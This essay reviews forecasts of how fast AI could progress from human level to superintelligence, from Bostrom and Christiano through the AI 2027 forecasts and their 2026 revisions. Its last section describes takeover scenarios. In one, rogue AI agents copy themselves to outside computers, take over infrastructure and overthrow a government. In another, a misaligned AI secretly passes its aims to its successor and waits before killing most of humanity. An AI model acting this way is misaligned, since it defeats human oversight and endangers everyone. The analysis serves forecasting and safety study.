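Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* put the question as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making an AI more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. If the AI supplies all of this effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, then its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and faster than exponentially when recalcitrance falls.

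Bostrom described three speeds at which AI could go from human-level to superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff was likely, partly because he expected AI to reach a "crossover", after which most of its further improvement would come from its own work.

Ordinary tools are very far from crossover. In the post's example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, it saves only 0.05 per cent of their time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. The post's author also doubts that recalcitrance would be low at human level. Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI could quickly improve by reading the whole internet, but its developers would presumably have trained it on the internet long before it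 reached that level.

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a "slow" takeoff in 2018. Despite the name, he expected AI to transform the world very fast, but continuously. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can double the world's output in a year, somebody will build a slightly worse one that can double it in several. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows at about 3 per cent a year and takes more than 20 years to double. To double in four, it would have to grow at about 19 per cent a year.

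A later forecast by Tom Davidson was also gradual by Yudkowsky's standards. Astral Codex Ten describes it as predicting that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

### How the older predictions have fared

Hanson was right that small advances would matter. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. None of the leading American companies has pulled far ahead of the others, either. But the progress comes from a handful of companies, not from the economy at large. Developers also didn't have to assemble a separate stock of knowledge for each skill, because one general training method taught networks languages, programming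 and mathematics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

No project has yet gone from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of protein shapes, and the week-long plan Yudkowsky described did not follow, but AlphaFold wasn't a general intelligence that could have carried out the rest of it. Progress could still jump later, even though it has been gradual so far. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, presents a view in which somebody discovers how to build extreme superintelligence at a point that is hard to predict.

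Bostrom's three speeds are hard to test because there was no single moment when AI reached human level. It now proves open conjectures in mathematics, yet METR still found it weak at judgement. Bostrom's crossover is easier to check. METR's estimates imply that AI accounts for about 38 per cent of Anthropic's current pace. By this crude measure, Anthropic hasn't reached crossover, but it is far closer than Google is in the example.

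AI's contribution to research has grown step by step, much as Christiano expected, but his forecast has become much shorter. In November 2026, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. World output can't complete a four-year doubling within a year, so if superintelligence came that soon, his 2018 test could still turn out to be right only if the economy took years to respond. Because the test combines the pace of AI research with the pace of the economy's response, it could give a reassuring result even after research had produced superintelligence.

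### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed recent estimate of the research clock comes from the supplement to a scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how a fictional company might automate its research during 2027. For the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, started the clock at a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human programmer at an AI company but is faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. They then estimated how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed them up:

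| Milestone | Median date | Time people alone would need to reach the next | Speed-up of research from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

At 25 times the human pace, 19 years of work would take about nine months. At 250 times, it would take less than a month. A simulation in which the speed-up rises as the work proceeds gives about four months. All the steps together would take roughly a year, with no increase in the compute used for training.

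The forecast allows for bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The estimates in the third column are the weakest part of the forecast, and the one-year figure is the middle of a very wide range of guesses. The 80 per cent interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and according to a note added in December 2025, the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

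The year 2027 in *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year, though readers often took it for a firm prediction. The authors' medians were later, and Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

AI Futures Project has since changed its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, the best score on a coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, compared with 85 in the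 scenario, although OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. If progress continued at that pace, and growth in compute and staff slowed as expected, the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue, which changed the dates only slightly.

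The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

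Being five months ahead is consistent with the 75 per cent figure, which averages many kinds of prediction. The five-month figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress. That speedup is the most relevant measure for the research clock, but the figure comes from one company.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach the new dates. Even if progress accelerates no further, extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments, gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. They also took their earlier model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. This date is the least convincing because it relies on histories that were very unlikely in the model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of such a speed-up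 by November was less than 4 per cent. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the predictions later.

Nearly all of these revisions concern when automated coding will arrive rather than how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland have given different estimates of that second period. In February, Kokotajlo's median was about a year. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview published in August, Lifland gave a median of two years and about a one-in-five chance of ten years or more.

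### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached an even shorter estimate from the same METR report. She writes that, if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She starts from her estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. If they now do a year's work in roughly a month, better AI should soon shorten that month, which would bring further improvements even sooner.

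A simple calculation, which is not Cotra's own, shows how such reasoning can lead to a date within a year. Suppose AI progress took one year to accelerate to twice its old pace, and that every further doubling of the pace requires the same amount of progress. Because progress is now twice as fast, the next doubling takes six months. The three after that take three months, six weeks and three weeks, so about 11 months after the first doubling, progress is 32 times as fast as it originally was.

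If each doubling of the pace instead requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes a full year, and a year from now progress is only four times as fast as it was originally. Both cases fit the same history, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each speed-up will produce the next as easily as before.

The extrapolation works only if AI adds research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find, so "naive" is a fair word for it. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, also reads the word as an acknowledgement that the calculation is oversimplified.

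METR's report strongly convinced Davidson that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately convinced him that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Although he was surprised by how much extra research labour came from a moderate gain in capability, he still thinks that limited compute could prevent such an acceleration.

Other forecasters disagree less than their reputations suggest. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a well-known sceptic of fast takeoff, sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries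 that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

### What AI researchers expect

Most of these forecasters know one another and use the same data, so asking a wider group is useful. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

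Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. They disagreed about how hard recursive improvement would be to achieve. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Eleven mentioned compute as a limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and running the experiments, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

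Researchers at AI companies see the newest systems first, which may improve their judgement. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and investors reward optimism. Academics told the interviewers that academic culture rewards criticism, and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot.

These interviews are better evidence of why the two groups disagree than of how long anything will take, and the sample is too limited to settle which group is right. Only one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and ten of the participants were found through personal networks and recommendations. People who thought the topic silly were presumably less likely to accept. The interviews also took place a year before METR's report and produced no common estimate of the research clock.

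### From superintelligence to control

Far fewer people have tried to estimate how long gaining control would take. The time depends on what the AI or its owner has to wait for.

A path to dominance that needs only software could be very fast. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario that Christiano considers possible within 6 to 12 months. A group of AI agents inside a company goes rogue, as in the Hugging Face incident but on a far larger scale, and gains effective control of the company. The agents copy themselves to outside computers, and billions of copies take over infrastructure connected to the internet, then overthrow the government. Those months include the time needed for AI research, so the time needed to gain control would have to be extremely short. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1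 per cent.

Every step except the last, ruling a country, could happen mostly on computers. For that step, the agents would need officials, soldiers and engineers to obey them, or at least not to resist, and some of these people would probably cut the power if they understood what was happening. Software alone might destroy a government in days without putting anything stable in its place.

*AI 2027* describes a path that depends on human consent. Its misaligned AI stays inside the company and secretly passes its own aims to its successor. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that within months the company might let such an AI make nearly all of its strategic decisions, simply because the AI made better ones, and that officials would feel pressure to do the same. Consent can therefore come quickly when people fear losing a race, but it can take years if the AI or its owner needs a new law, a court's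 approval or the agreement of a foreign power.

In the scenario's worse ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the AI doesn't kill most of humanity until 2030. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why such a capable AI would wait so long. Lifland said the authors had no strong view on the exact delay. The AI has little to lose by waiting, and it spends 2028 and 2029 having people, and then robots, build factories and power stations until it no longer needs human help.

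How long the AI takes to gain control in *AI 2027* therefore depends on what counts as control. It takes almost no time if control means that people can no longer change the outcome, because Lifland places that moment in late 2027, but more than two years if it means that the AI can survive without people. The extra time would do people little good, since they would spend it building what the AI needed.

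People who rule through AI could skip this last stage, because a dictator can keep relying on human workers as long as they obey. A small group might therefore take control sooner than an AI that wanted full independence, though the group would have to stay united and keep its subordinates loyal. In the scenario's other ending, the leading company slows down for a few months and aligns its AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, power then falls by default to a few dozen technology leaders and members of the American executive branch, who are too divided to become a crushing dictatorship.

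Factories are the slowest part of most routes. In Binder's model, the first doubling of the electricity supply alone takes about four years. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to solve robotics soon and make dramatic leaps in other fields within years. Economic dominance could take longer. Sytsma's model starts from a lead in AI rather than from superintelligence. In that model, a leader with an intelligence explosion took a median of about ten years to become a hundred times as rich as its follower.

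Superhuman AI might also have to wait for experiments. Suppose a new weapon takes ten rounds of development, each with two weeks of thinking and four of building and testing. The project takes 60 weeks, and an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 40. *Superintelligence 6* notes that the writer Kevin Kelly made this kind of objection to fast takeoff. But a better designer may also need fewer tests. If three rounds were enough, the AI would finish the weapon in 12 weeks. Genewein and colleagues add that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or reshape matter at will. The wait would therefore depend on what the AI needed to build, and an AI that could choose its route to dominance would presumably avoid routes with long waits.

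The table compares the estimates. "Start" means the time until AI can do AI research by itself.

| Author | Date | Clock | Length | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | Research | Weeks or hours | Each rewrite of the AI makes the next one easier |
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | Control | About a week | Proteins made to order can build tiny machines |
| Hanson | 2008 | Both, for the whole economy | Doublings of a month or less | Advances spread between many projects |
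| Bostrom | 2014 | Research | Probably minutes to years | Effort grows faster than recalcitrance |
| Christiano | 2018 | Both, measured by world output | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Weaker AI changes the economy before stronger AI exists |
| Davidson, in Astral Codex Ten | 2023 | Start and research | About 3 years from 20 to 100 per cent of jobs, then up to 1 more | AI helps with AI research as it improves |
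| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Control | Years | Superintelligence speeds up robotics and other sciences |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Research | About 1 year | AI speeds up research 5-fold at first and 2,000-fold by the end |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Control | Over 2 years | The AI waits until it can survive without people |
| Lifland, in AXRP | August 2026 | Research | Median 2 years, with a long tail | AI's feedback on its own progress may be strong or weak |
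| Cotra | November 2026 | Start and research | Less than 1 year | Acceleration keeps compounding |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Start | Some time in 2027 | METR is right about Anthropic, and nobody slows down |
| Christiano, in Patel | November 2026 | Start and research | One chance in three of under 1 year | Developers don't slow down |
| Sytsma | 2026 | Control, economic only | Median about 10 years | The leader's gap keeps compounding |

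Subtracting one median forecast date from another can give the wrong estimate of the time between two AI milestones. Lifland's median dates were 2032 for automated coding and 2035 for AI better than top experts at nearly everything, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The dates are three years apart because both the wait for automated coding and the time after it have a small chance of being extremely long, and those possible delays add up to push the later date back.
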